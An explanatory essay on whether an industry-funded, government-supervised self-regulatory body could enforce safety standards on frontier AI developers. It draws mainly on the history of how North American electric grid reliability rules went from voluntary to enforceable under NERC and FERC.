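# Can an industry self-regulatory organization enforce safety standards for frontier AI developers?

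## What a supervised self-regulatory organization is

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, funded by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for the companies in it. An SRO is "supervised" when a government agency must approve its rules and can review its decisions. The United States has supervised SROs for stockbroking, futures trading, horse racing and the high-voltage power grid.

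In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded body of this kind for AI in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Within a week the White House chief of staff was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Nobody has tried such a body for AI, so it is hard to judge from the proposals alone whether it could make developers follow safety rules. There is a record for the power grid, where one organization ran voluntary rules for decades and has enforced binding ones since 2007.

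### From a company's promise to a government regulator

Four arrangements for holding a company to a safety rule fit on one scale, running from the least outside control to the most.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own promise | The company | The company, or an auditor it hires | Nobody, apart from customers, investors and the press | The company, whenever it likes |
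| A voluntary industry association | The members together | The members, or association staff with the members' consent | The association, which can at most expel a member | Any member |
| A supervised SRO | The SRO, with the agency's approval | The SRO's staff, with the agency able to step in | The SRO, subject to review by the agency and the courts | Only a company that gives up the regulated business |
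| Direct regulation | A government agency | The agency's inspectors, or private checkers it accepts | The agency or a court | Only a company that gives up the regulated business |

A current example of company promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI), which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. They committed their companies to internal controls on frontier models, an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator to check those controls, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors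 by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports. A company that misses those dates may be embarrassed, but it faces no fine under the accord.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to settle common standards, which moves the accord a step toward a voluntary association. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), now the grid's SRO, worked as a voluntary industry organization for over 30 years, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that supervises it today. A voluntary association can draw on its members' engineers to write good rules, but a member that finds a rule expensive can ignore it or leave, and that member may well be the one whose conduct most worries the others.

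Five features separate a supervised SRO from an association. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), which proposes a supervised SRO for AI, describes all five.

A statute defines a class of companies that must join and follow the rules, whether or not they agree with them. A company can also be bound by the rules without having a vote. Thomas, for example, would make foreign AI firms comply with an American SRO's rules without giving them votes or board seats.

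Companies under an SRO must pay the fees that fund it, whereas the members who fund an association can stop paying. Because the fees are compulsory, the SRO doesn't depend on yearly appropriations by Congress. But the fees also raise the suspicion that the staff will serve the companies that fund them, which is partly why the SRO's budget usually needs its supervisor's approval.

The rules have the force of law, so a company that breaks one can face a penalty. Under American constitutional doctrine, a private body cannot make binding rules without government approval, so the supervisor must approve each rule before it takes effect. A company that disputes a decision can appeal, first to the supervising agency and then to a federal court.

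By these tests, Hassabis's body would begin as a voluntary association. Developers would at first voluntarily share their models with it for up to 30 days before release. It would become something like a supervised SRO only later, when a model would have to pass the body's assessment before its developer could release it in the US.

Under direct regulation, no private body stands between the government and the companies it regulates. The usual American comparison is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose own officials set safety rules for aircraft and can ground them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a similar agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. Members of Congress have since drafted bills with similar aims. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three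 serious ones in December 2026, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Even these bills fall at different points near the end of the scale. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations to do the testing. A government can keep the power to punish and still leave much of the checking to private bodies, so it helps to ask separately who writes the rules, who checks compliance and who punishes violations under any proposal. Organizations labeled "self-regulatory" can differ on all three. An SRO whose supervisor rewrites its rules and reopens its cases is close to a government agency in practice, while one whose supervisor approves everything without reading it is close to a trade association with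 the power to fine.

### How the grid works, and why one company's fault can spread

In an electric power system, generators make electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and local distribution lines bring it to homes and businesses. The first systems were separate, each serving a single town or region. Utilities connected them as demand grew, especially after the Second World War, because large power plants made cheaper electricity than small ones but needed more customers, and because connected utilities could draw on one another's generators when one of their own failed.

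North America has four separate electric networks, called interconnections. One covers roughly the eastern two-thirds of the continental United States and much of Canada, another covers the west, and Texas and Québec each have their own. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), a FERC staff guide, describes each interconnection as "essentially one large machine". Nearly 3,500 utility organizations share the American system, which serves over 334 million people. Within an interconnection, customers use electricity the instant generators produce it, so operators must keep supply and demand balanced at every moment.

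The grid has many owners, and a failure on one owner's lines can spread to the others'. When a transmission line fails, its power shifts immediately to the remaining lines. If those were already heavily loaded, they can overheat and sag, or protective equipment can switch them off, which shifts the power again to lines farther away. The problem may stay small and local for some minutes before it seriously affects companies in other states. The blackout of August 2003 began in Ohio and spread through eastern Canada into New York and New England.

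Connections between electric utilities can spread a failure, but they also prevent many failures, because a utility that loses a generator on a hot afternoon can draw power from its neighbors. Utilities therefore have good reason to stay connected, but they need some assurance about how the others behave.

Reliability standards are meant to give that assurance. They are legally binding requirements, approved by FERC, for planning, operating or protecting the high-voltage grid. For example, trees that grow into or fall onto transmission lines have been a major cause of cascading blackouts, so the standards require the owners of these lines to run a vegetation management program that keeps trees clear of them. An owner that trims too little saves money but puts part of the risk on other companies' customers, and those companies cannot trim the trees themselves.

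Other standards cover operator training, communication between control rooms, back-up plans for emergencies, physical security and cybersecurity. FERC counted over 80 standards in effect in August 2023, 13 of them on cybersecurity. They have limits that matter when people use the grid as a model. They do not apply to local distribution lines, which state commissions oversee, and FERC has no authority over whether a region builds enough power plants. FERC's staff also write in the primer that Congress did not "outlaw" blackouts and that nobody can guarantee against them, though a company can be punished for failing to do what a standard requires.

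### Who answers to whom

The legal basis is Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005. It set up a chain with four links.

FERC, the independent federal agency at the top of this system, had long regulated the economics of interstate electricity, such as the rates utilities charge one another, when Section 215 gave it a direct role in reliability. It approves each proposed standard or sends it back, approves NERC's annual budget, and reviews penalties. It can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular problem, but Congress did not authorize FERC to write the standard itself.

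FERC certified NERC in 2006 as the country's "Electric Reliability Organization", the statute's name for the grid's SRO. NERC is a not-for-profit corporation that develops standards with the industry, monitors compliance and enforces the standards subject to FERC's oversight. It also works in Canada and part of Mexico because the grid crosses the borders, but FERC has authority only in the United States. Section 215 requires NERC to be independent of the companies it regulates and also to give them "fair stakeholder representation" in choosing its board and filling its committees. These two requirements are in tension, and much of the argument over the SRO model is about whether a body can meet both.

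NERC delegates most day-to-day checking to six Regional Entities, including the Western Electricity Coordinating Council and the Texas Reliability Entity. Each entity's staff carry out audits and spot checks and investigate disturbances in its region.

The bottom tier consists of the registered entities, the companies and public bodies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid and that NERC has listed as bound by its standards. Congress included city-owned utilities, rural cooperatives and federal power agencies. FERC does not otherwise regulate many of these, and a good number had never had a federal overseer before.

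Suppose a transmission owner has let trees grow too near a line. The Regional Entity, a private body, learns of the problem, perhaps from an audit or the owner, and assesses how much risk it posed to the grid. If a penalty follows, NERC reviews it and submits it to FERC, a federal agency. FERC may then approve the penalty, change it, return it for reconsideration or start its own enforcement action. The owner can ask FERC to review the case before the penalty takes effect.

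The more familiar American case is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hassabis named FINRA as his model, and Bessent's plan would reportedly put the AI body under the SEC. FINRA and NERC share a basic design, but their supervisors have different powers. The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" an SRO's rules, as Thomas points out, though it seldom edits them. FERC cannot rewrite a reliability standard itself. If NERC responds to an order with a weak draft, FERC can reject it and ask for another, so NERC and its industry voters have more control over the wording of their rules than FINRA has.

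The two bodies also deal with different harms. FINRA largely regulates how brokers treat investors, while NERC's rules address technical failures that can spread from the company that caused them to people who never dealt with it. Such failures are closer to what worries people about advanced AI, which is one reason to study NERC as well as FINRA.

### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

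Deciding whom the rules should bind is fairly easy for the electric grid, because a transmission line is a large physical object with an owner. It is harder for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because someone has to decide which models count as "most capable".

One approach counts the computation used to train a model. Thomas would begin with any entity that maintains a model trained on 10²⁶ or more floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). When he wrote in July 2026, only a handful of models on the market met that threshold. The threshold is simple to state, but the scale of training is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and Thomas expects a capability test to replace the threshold eventually. The European Union's AI Act also uses a computation threshold. Anthropic has proposed a combination of company-level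 financial triggers.

Hassabis would define the frontier directly by capability. A model would count as frontier-class if it reached certain scores on a set of benchmarks, and the company that built it would become a "Frontier Lab". The standards body would choose and update the benchmarks. Thomas gives that job to the supervisor, with the SRO only advising, because the boundary determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, and established companies have an interest in drawing it to suit themselves. I think Thomas is right, because a body that companies fund and help to govern should not also decide which of their competitors it covers.

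A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do when a model shows them. The dangers usually include help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A framework typically describes levels of capability and the safeguards required at each, such as tighter security around the model or a delay in its release. It serves some of the same purposes as a reliability standard for a utility, but each developer writes its own framework, while every owner of a covered transmission line must follow the same rule on trees.

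A safety framework therefore starts as a company's own promise, but a statute can make it a legal duty. The version of the FRONTIER Act that House members introduced in July 2026 would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with obligations that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

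## How grid reliability rules went from voluntary to enforceable

On November 9, 1965, a blackout cut power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and southeastern Ontario. An informal committee of utilities had been writing operating guides for the connected grid since 1962, but no company had to follow them. Within a month, the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, told the president that one state could not effectively regulate a network that crossed state lines. A witness quoted that statement to the U.S. Senate decades later because Congress still had not acted on it.

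### A council without powers

A bill of 1967 would have created a council on power coordination. Congress did not pass it, but according to NERC's *Milestones*, the organization's own chronology, it spurred the industry to organize. On June 1, 1968, the utilities founded the National Electric Reliability Council, with nine regional organizations under it. ("National" later became "North American".)

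Members sent the council their criteria, and it developed common ones from them. Jonathan First and Leigh Anne Faugust, two FERC lawyers, write in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025) that compliance relied "entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest". A careless utility could cause blackouts for its neighbors, so they had good reason to complain, and it had to keep working with them. A member that broke a rule faced embarrassment but no fine, as under the AI companies' accord of September 2026.

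The next big blackout, in New York City in July 1977, changed little. Congress afterward let the federal government propose reliability standards, but only voluntary ones, and the government never used that power. NERC absorbed the 1962 committee in 1980, and in 1987 it began to separate requirements ("shall do this") from advice ("should do this"). The distinction mattered to engineers, but a company faced the same consequences for ignoring either.

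In 1992 NERC's trustees stated for the first time, in one of six Agreements in Principle, that conformance to NERC and regional policies should be mandatory. But NERC had no authority to make anyone comply. In 1991 and 1992, as Congress worked on a major energy bill, it had lobbied to keep responsibility for reliability away from FERC, even though a federal role could have made the rules binding.

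### Why competition weakened peer pressure

The Energy Policy Act of 1992 opened the wholesale electricity business to more competition. Until then, the industry had consisted mostly of heavily regulated companies that generated, transmitted and delivered power themselves. Independent generators then entered, along with marketers who bought and resold power. Some of the newcomers were unregulated, and many had never sat on the old committees.

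Operators keep spare generating capacity ready in case a plant fails, and a utility that keeps plenty of it protects its neighbors as well as itself. Before competition, the utility's customers paid for that protection through regulated rates and could not switch suppliers. Once several companies were selling to the same buyers, a company could keep less in reserve, charge a lower price, and still rely on its neighbors in an emergency. If the neighbors complained, the company could dismiss their complaints as commercially motivated, because they were now also its competitors.

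Industry managers said much the same at the time. The Western Systems Coordinating Council, the regional organization for the western grid, told the government that voluntary rules had worked well enough among integrated utilities. It believed competition had since eroded the interests those utilities shared.

Competition also gave companies reason to distrust the rules. When a line is close to overloading, operators can cut back the power transfers scheduled across it, a procedure called transmission loading relief. FERC reported that these cutbacks rose by 354 percent in the Southeast between the summers of 1999 and 2000, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Reliability compliance up in 2000, NERC says* (2001). The agency suspected that utilities were using the procedure well beyond the extreme conditions it was meant for. A customer whose transfer was cut often had to pay for the transmission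 anyway. The owner of an overloaded line might also be competing to sell power with the company whose transfer it was cutting, so a newcomer could reasonably wonder whether reliability was the reason. NERC opened investigations into whether the cutbacks were fair and had finished five by the end of 2000.

A body that wanted to punish rule-breakers therefore needed the power to fine them, and it needed newcomers to believe that the established utilities were not running it for their own benefit.

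On January 6, 1997, NERC's trustees voted unanimously that the regional councils must comply with NERC's policies. Until then, the councils had been obliged only to make their "best efforts". Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Frontlines* (1997) quoted the board's explanation that "peer pressure will not be sufficient". The board had moved from a principle to a requirement in five years. It still had no legal means to enforce the new policy, and the regional councils had no authority over companies that had not joined them.

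### The western contracts

The western council found a way to fine companies by contract, without a statute. After two major blackouts hit the region in 1996, some council members agreed to pay fines if they broke certain rules. The council began a trial of the system in February 1998 and signed contracts with transmission operators in June 1999.

The council had 107 member systems and covered 14 states, two Canadian provinces and part of Mexico, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Approves Procedures to Establish and Enforce Electric Power Reliability Standards* (1999). It had picked 17 criteria as critical and planned to phase them in. It began with four, which covered reserves, the balance of supply and demand, limits on power flows over major lines, and the automatic equipment that keeps generators' voltage steady.

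The reserve rule gives an idea of how exact these criteria were. Joseph Comish, who ran the council's training of grid operators, explained it under oath in the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Deposition of Joseph W. Comish* (2001). An operator had to compare two numbers and hold contingency reserves at least equal to the larger:

- the capacity it would lose in the worst single failure on its system
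- 5 percent of the demand it served from hydroelectric plants plus 7 percent of the demand it served from thermal plants (those that make electricity from heat)

An operator that served 1,000 megawatts from each kind of plant had to hold 5 percent of one and 7 percent of the other in reserve, a total of 120 megawatts, or enough to cover its largest possible loss, whichever was greater. If its largest generator produced 500 megawatts, it had to hold 500. If its largest possible loss was only 50 megawatts, it had to hold 120. At least half of the reserve had to be "spinning", which means running and ready to pick up load. Anyone with the operator's data could work out whether it had complied.

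The rule was exact, but its definition of "load" was still open to dispute. Lawyers for California's grid operator and for an association of on-site generators both questioned Comish about businesses that make their own electricity and use the grid only as a backup. He said an operator had to count their demand as well. In one worked example, a business using 100 megawatts from its own thermal generator raised the required reserve from 120 megawatts to 127. The definition therefore mattered commercially, because who pays for the extra seven megawatts affects whether it is worthwhile for a business to generate its own power.

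An operator that signed the contract promised to follow the criteria and to pay if it did not. It also had to include the criteria in its agreements with newly connecting generators and make a good-faith effort to add them to its existing agreements. The council graded violations on four levels, which the Department of Justice described in its letter to the council's lawyers.

| Level | Conduct | Sanction |
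|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor or first-time noncompliance | A letter for the first two violations, then a payment |
| 2 | Significant or repeated noncompliance | A letter for the first violation, then a payment |
| 3 | Persistent violations or a major incident | A payment from the first violation |
| 4 | Persistent or flagrant noncompliance | A payment from the first violation |

The letters went to a company's senior management. Payments started at $1,000 or $1 per megawatt-hour, whichever was higher. The top rate was $10,000 or $10 per megawatt-hour, whichever was higher. The money helped pay for the program, which the council expected to cost $500,000 to $1 million a year.

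The council relied on data from the operators and generators themselves to catch violations. A company that disputed a finding could appeal to a committee with one member from each of seven parts of the industry, including state and local regulators. It could then go to outside dispute resolution, and finally to FERC or the courts. FERC approved the system as an experiment. Because competitors who agree to fine one another may be breaking antitrust law, the council also asked the Justice Department for its view. The department said it did not intend to sue, but reserved the right to do so if companies used the system against their competitors.

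On a smaller scale, the voluntary system already did much of what NERC does today. It graded violations, imposed fines and had an appeals process that ended with a federal agency. But no operator had to sign up, and the council could not sanction one that stayed out.

Operators that signed could also leave. The 1999 *Reliability Management System Agreement* between the Western Systems Coordinating Council and Salt River Project, an Arizona utility, allowed the utility to withdraw for any reason on a year's notice. If FERC accepted a new or revised criterion that would hurt the utility, the utility had 45 days to decide whether to withdraw and could then leave on 15 days' notice. The council therefore risked losing members whenever it tightened its rules, and those with the most to fix would probably leave first. The council also could not use the contract to make an operator build anything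 for someone else's benefit.

The council imposed sanctions under the contracts. In fiscal year 2000, one federal agency that sold about 45 billion kilowatt-hours of power incurred two, totaling $3,000. That sum would not have troubled an organization of its size, though a letter to its senior managers might have. The agency considered the total extremely low and a good result, which suggests that its managers were at least tracking sanctions.

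The low sanction total does not show that the contracts made the western grid safer. It could mean that operators were careful, or that the council was checking only a few criteria with data from the companies concerned. It would help to know how often operators broke the same criteria before 1998, and how those that signed compared with those that did not. Comish himself called the council an organization "in transition from voluntary to somewhat less voluntary" in testimony that the California ISO, the state's grid operator, has published.

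### The 1997 panel and the consensus bill

While the western council was drafting contracts, two groups studied what a national system would need: a task force that the Department of Energy convened in January 1997 and an independent "blue ribbon" panel that NERC appointed the same year. Both concluded that the rules had to be mandatory and that this would require federal legislation.

The panel proposed "audited self-regulation", in which one organization would have the authority to set, measure and enforce standards. The industry would supply the engineering knowledge, because a government agency would struggle to match it. But competing companies could not be trusted to judge one another, so the organization would need an independent board, and government agencies would have to oversee and approve its work.

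NERC began turning itself into that organization before any law required it to. Within about a year it had a new mission, a new corporate design, a procedure for drafting standards and a plan for enforcing them. First and Faugust note that the design borrowed heavily from the SEC's system of self-regulatory organizations. One of those organizations, the National Association of Securities Dealers, later became FINRA, which Hassabis took as his model for AI.

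In January 1999 NERC elected nine independent members to its board. That year it began a pilot of its enforcement program, covering 22 standards. In 2000 it expanded the pilot to 57 measurements and recorded 681 violations, as the Oil & Gas Journal reported. The regional councils and their members were about 90 percent compliant, which NERC called a marked improvement on the year before. NERC calculated a fine for each violation, but the fines were only simulated.

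The 90 percent figure deserves some caution because the program took in 3,208 self-certifications, in which companies vouched for their own compliance, but carried out only 319 audits. NERC's staff wrote that they needed more audits and spot checks before they could be confident in what companies had certified. They also could not tell from simulated fines whether real ones would be large enough to change behavior. Some companies on the grid did not know that the rules applied to them. Others stayed out, which they could do because the regional councils had no authority over non-members. NERC warned that companies outside the program might pose "a significant risk to reliability". Michael Gent, NERC's president, said the organization was running the exercise to have a working program ready as soon as Congress passed a law.

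The wording of that law was ready too. Several drafts were in circulation by 1998, and NERC, the Department of Energy and the industry merged them into one, which NERC's board approved on February 1, 1999. Its supporters disagreed about much else in electricity policy. They included the trade associations of the investor-owned utilities, city-owned utilities, rural cooperatives and independent generators, a group representing large industrial customers, and the energy trader Enron.

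Congress nevertheless took more than six years to pass it. Disagreement over the text caused part of the delay. First and Faugust identify two disputes that ran from mid-1998 to mid-1999, one over the agreements that would govern the regional bodies and the other over how to divide responsibility between the states and the federal government. Both were about who would hold power under the new system, and agreement that rules should be mandatory did not settle them.

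Congress was a larger obstacle. The consensus wording went into several bills to restructure the electricity industry, including the Clinton administration's own, but none passed. Almost everyone in the industry supported the reliability provision, but it could become law only if Congress also agreed on how electricity markets should work, which was far more divisive. While the power stayed on, reliability alone gave legislators little reason to hurry.

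In the spring of 2001, NERC tried to go further without Congress by electing an independent board and declaring itself a standard-setting organization. The energy reporter Kate Thomas (2001) wrote in *NERC's plan to set electric grid standards raises questions* that this alarmed some parts of the industry, and that people were asking whether decisions about access to power lines would rest on reliability or on commercial considerations. Reorganizing could not give NERC the legitimacy that a statute would bring.

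### The blackout of August 2003

At 2:14 p.m. on August 14, 2003, computers began failing at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. The problems were continuing shortly after 3:00, when the first of three major FirstEnergy transmission lines failed. The other two had failed by 3:57, and smaller lines in the area were failing too. Just before 4:06, about an hour after the first major line failed, another major line between the Sammis and Star substations disconnected, and the failure spread beyond Ohio. About six minutes later, by 4:12, the northeastern grid had broken into separate islands.

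The blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Parts of the United States were without power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The estimated cost in the United States was $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada's economic output fell by 0.7 percent that month.

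In the days that followed, Gent told reporters, "Either somebody broke the rules or we don't have the right rules in place" (ENR, *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*). Which it was mattered a good deal to Congress, because if every company had followed the rules, the remedy might have been better engineering standards, which NERC could have written under the old system.

The two governments' joint investigation found that companies had violated NERC's standards and that the violations contributed directly to the blackout, as First and Faugust recount. The investigators traced the cause to operator mistakes, poor line maintenance and a shortage of reactive power in FirstEnergy's area, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004). Grids need reactive power to maintain voltage. NERC's members had helped write the standards and had agreed to them, but no US authority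 could punish a company for ignoring them.

Ontario had made NERC's policies and planning standards mandatory in May 2002, more than a year before the blackout. But its law bound only companies within the province. Ontario still lost power because of a failure that began with a company in Ohio, where the same standards were voluntary.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force told the president and the prime minister that the 2003 blackout could have been prevented. It wrote that, "first and foremost", the two countries had to make compliance with reliability standards mandatory, with substantial penalties. NERC's own panel and the Department of Energy's task force had recommended mandatory compliance in 1997, but now the advice came from two governments, after a blackout that had affected tens of millions of people.

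### The 2005 law and the first binding standards

Congress still needed almost two years to pass the legislation. *Senate Hearing 108-444* records that the reliability section was once again part of a much wider energy bill. The senator who opened that hearing reminded those present that the grid was running on voluntary rules. The Energy Policy Act became law on August 8, 2005, and added Section 215 to the Federal Power Act. First and Faugust write that it used the consensus wording "almost verbatim".

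Unlike the western contracts, Section 215 bound every company that owned, operated or used the high-voltage grid, whether or not it signed anything. It also let FERC certify a single organization to write and enforce the standards. To be certified, an organization had to be independent, represent the industry fairly, and be able to enforce standards that would provide "an adequate level of reliability". It had to offer public notice, a chance to comment and due process when it wrote standards, and follow impartial procedures when it imposed penalties. It also had to spread its costs fairly among electricity users and seek recognition in Canada and Mexico.

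Many of these conditions addressed suspicions from the 1990s. A small power producer that feared its larger competitors would write the rules could now comment on a proposed rule before it took effect and appeal to FERC if it was fined.

NERC applied for certification on April 4, 2006, and submitted 102 standards. FERC certified it on July 20. The following January, the North American Electric Reliability Council became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. FERC, which until then had mainly regulated energy markets, set up an Office of Electric Reliability. On March 15, 2007, FERC approved the first 83 standards, and in April it approved agreements by which NERC delegated monitoring and enforcement to eight Regional Entities (now six).

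The standards became enforceable on June 18, 2007. Companies could then be fined up to $1 million a day for a violation, a hundred times the flat $10,000 in the western council's top sanction.

### How much the blackout explains

The timing fits the view that the August 2003 blackout caused the reform. The consensus bill had been stuck for more than four years before the blackout, and it passed in the first major energy law afterward. First and Faugust, who know the earlier efforts well, credit the blackout with creating the political momentum.

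But the blackout explains very little of what the law contained. It seems to have prompted the passage of a design that was already finished. The industry had agreed on the wording in February 1999, and NERC had elected independent board members and was running a trial enforcement program years before the blackout.

The 1965 blackout, like the one in 2003, affected tens of millions of people, but it led to a voluntary council. The New York blackout of 1977 led to a federal power that nobody used, and the western outages of 1996 led to contracts that companies could decline. Congress had no agreed bill before it at the time of any of these earlier blackouts. From 1999 until the 2003 blackout it had one, but there was no comparable disaster and nothing passed. The binding law therefore seems to have needed both an agreed bill and a major blackout, although four blackouts are too few to prove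 this and they differed in many other ways. The 2003 blackout was the largest, and it came after competition had convinced most of the industry that peer pressure no longer worked, which was not the case in 1965 or 1977.

Section 215 might have passed in 2005 even without the blackout, since it was one part of a broad energy law with many other purposes. The two-year delay after the blackout makes this more plausible, because Congress could have passed the reliability section on its own in the autumn of 2003 if the blackout had created enough support for it.

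Calling the design "finished" is also a slight overstatement, because the word fits the institution, with its independent board and federal oversight, better than it fits the rules. Much of NERC's rulebook in 2003 still consisted of policies and guides from the voluntary years, and a regulator can't easily fine a company for departing from a guide. NERC didn't turn this material into 90 measurable standards until November 2004, fifteen months after the blackout. FERC did not accept everything NERC filed, and when enforcement began in 2007, companies were still following some of the standards voluntarily, as good utility practice.

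## How reliability standards are written, voted on and approved

Anyone can ask NERC for a new reliability standard, but the companies that would have to follow it vote on the wording before it goes to NERC's board and then to FERC for approval. FERC can reject the standard but cannot change its wording.

The physical security standard recently went through the whole process. It requires transmission line owners to identify which of their substations could set off a cascading failure if attackers disabled them. On December 15, 2022, after a rise in reported attacks on substations, FERC ordered NERC to check whether the standard was adequate. NERC's staff found that owners were making these assessments inconsistently and recommended changes, according to the papers for NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026).

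### From a request to a ballot

A project starts with a Standard Authorization Request, a form that should set out the technical case for a rule. NERC's Standards Committee can accept the request, send it back or reject it. If the committee accepts, it invites comments for 30 days and appoints a drafting team, which relies heavily on volunteers from the industry.

NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper by a task force reviewing the process, describes the next steps. The team publishes a draft for at least 45 days of comment. Anyone registered with NERC as a voter can join the "ballot pool" for that standard during the first 30 days, and the pool votes in the last ten days. After the first ballot, the pool normally stays closed, even if the project runs for years.

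NERC sorts the voters into ten segments:

1. transmission owners
2. regional grid operators
3. utilities that supply customers ("load-serving entities")
4. utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines
5. electricity generators
6. brokers, aggregators and marketers
7. large electricity users
8. small electricity users
9. federal, state and provincial regulators and other government bodies
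10. regional reliability organizations, including the Regional Entities

A company and its affiliates get one vote in each segment for which they qualify, so a utility that owns both power lines and power plants can vote at least twice.

A ballot counts only if at least 75 percent of the pool responds, and the standard passes only with a two-thirds majority of the weighted vote. NERC calculates the weighted vote by averaging the share of "yes" votes in each segment across the segments that voted, leaving out abstentions and "no" votes that come without a comment. A segment with fewer than ten voters gets a tenth of a full segment's weight for each voter.

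The weighting can make a large difference. In an example from NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), 346 voters approve a standard and 116 reject it, which is 75 percent approval by a simple count. But the generators vote 10 to 7 against, and average approval across the eight segments that voted is 68.6 percent, just enough to pass. The standard would have failed if two of the ten grid operators had switched from yes to no, or if 38 of the 240 transmission owners who voted had done so.

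NERC weights votes this way to keep the most numerous kind of company from controlling the rules. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) states that no two interest categories may dominate the process and that no single category may defeat a proposal. If all ten segments voted at full weight and each was unanimous, four could block a standard but three could not.

The first draft of the new physical security standard failed badly, and the team needed three more to pass the threshold.

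| Ballot closed | Weighted approval | Share of pool responding |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 11.67% | 84.69% |
| November 2024 | 47.37% | 89.15% |
| July 2025 | 57.27% | 82.94% |
| May 2026 | 79.21% | 79.52% |

Some objections were technical. Owners have to simulate an electrical fault at a substation, and commenters asked whether the standard should specify a three-phase fault, which is usually the most severe kind. The team answered that other faults are sometimes worse and let owners choose the fault as long as they justified the choice. Other commenters objected to the cost and wanted owners that had found no critical substations to repeat the assessment every 60 months, but the team kept the interval at 36 months.

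After a draft passes, the team usually holds a ten-day final ballot, in which earlier votes stand unless a voter changes them. The team can skip this ballot if approval has reached 85 percent and it plans no further changes. The board then decides whether to adopt the standard and send it to FERC. The physical security standard was on the board's agenda for June 17, 2026. FERC approved it on September 10, with a compliance deadline of October 1, 2028, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026). That deadline is almost six years after FERC first asked whether the old standard was good enough.

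Some standards move faster. In June 2025 FERC ordered NERC to extend a rule on monitoring computer networks to certain access-control systems outside the protected network. NERC's draft won 84 percent approval on its first ballot and reached the board within a year. FERC had already decided what the rule should cover, so voters had much less to argue about.

### FERC's power to refuse and its lack of power to edit

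FERC approves a standard that it finds just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory, and in the public interest. Section 215 requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition. If FERC disapproves of any part of a standard, it must remand the standard, or send it back, to NERC. FERC has told NERC that a standard need not reflect the industry's best practice but must not be set at the "lowest common denominator."

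When FERC orders a standard on a specific matter, its regulations allow it to set a deadline. NERC must respond, but it can offer a different solution if it shows that the alternative would work equally well.

FERC seldom remands a standard. By spring 2025 it had sent back only three standards, three interpretations of standards and one definition, by First and Faugust's count. It usually approves a flawed standard and orders NERC to improve it, so that companies have to follow the standard while NERC revises it. When FERC approved the first 83 standards in 2007, it ordered changes to 56 of them, in more than 330 separate directives. By March 2016 it had issued 819 directives.

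If a rule contained an exemption that let too many companies escape, the SEC could delete the exemption itself. FERC would have to explain the problem to NERC and wait for a new draft, which normally has to win another industry ballot. The SEC could also edit the proposed AI body's rules if the body came under the SEC, as Bessent's plan reportedly provides, and Congress gave the SEC its usual powers. A government agency's power to edit is also relevant to whether a private body can constitutionally write rules.

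### The conflict of 2010

Companies soon complained that FERC's many directives kept their engineers on drafting teams and away from their regular work for too long. They also argued that such detailed orders left little room for NERC's expertise. FERC complained that NERC was too slow. In 2007 NERC had estimated that most standards would take 12 months and complicated ones 15, but the average was 21.7 months. After three years NERC had dealt with only about 15 percent of the directives from 2007.

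The ballot let the industry resist a FERC order without going to court, because voters could keep rejecting the drafts that would carry it out. FERC found that this had delayed one project indefinitely. In March 2010 it ordered NERC to change its rules so that a vote could not prevent NERC from complying with FERC's orders.

NERC and several trade associations asked FERC to reconsider. They argued that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards, which Congress had not authorized. FERC denied this and refused to reconsider. It held that NERC had to respond to a directive but could choose how. Anyone who thought a directive was unlawful could ask for a rehearing and then go to court.

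In 2011 FERC approved a new rule, Section 321, for cases in which the normal process fails to produce a standard that answers a FERC directive. NERC's board can then do one of three things:

- return the draft to the Standards Committee with instructions
- hold a technical conference, followed by a ballot that needs only 60 percent approval
- have the committee or NERC's management prepare a standard that complies

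The board did not use this power for 13 years. The power may still have had some effect, since voters knew the board could override them, and by March 2016 NERC had addressed 773 of the 819 directives in the backlog.

Section 321 applies only when FERC has issued a directive. In 2023 FERC approved Section 322, which lets the board order a standard without a directive in extraordinary circumstances if the usual process has failed, such as when voters are deadlocked.

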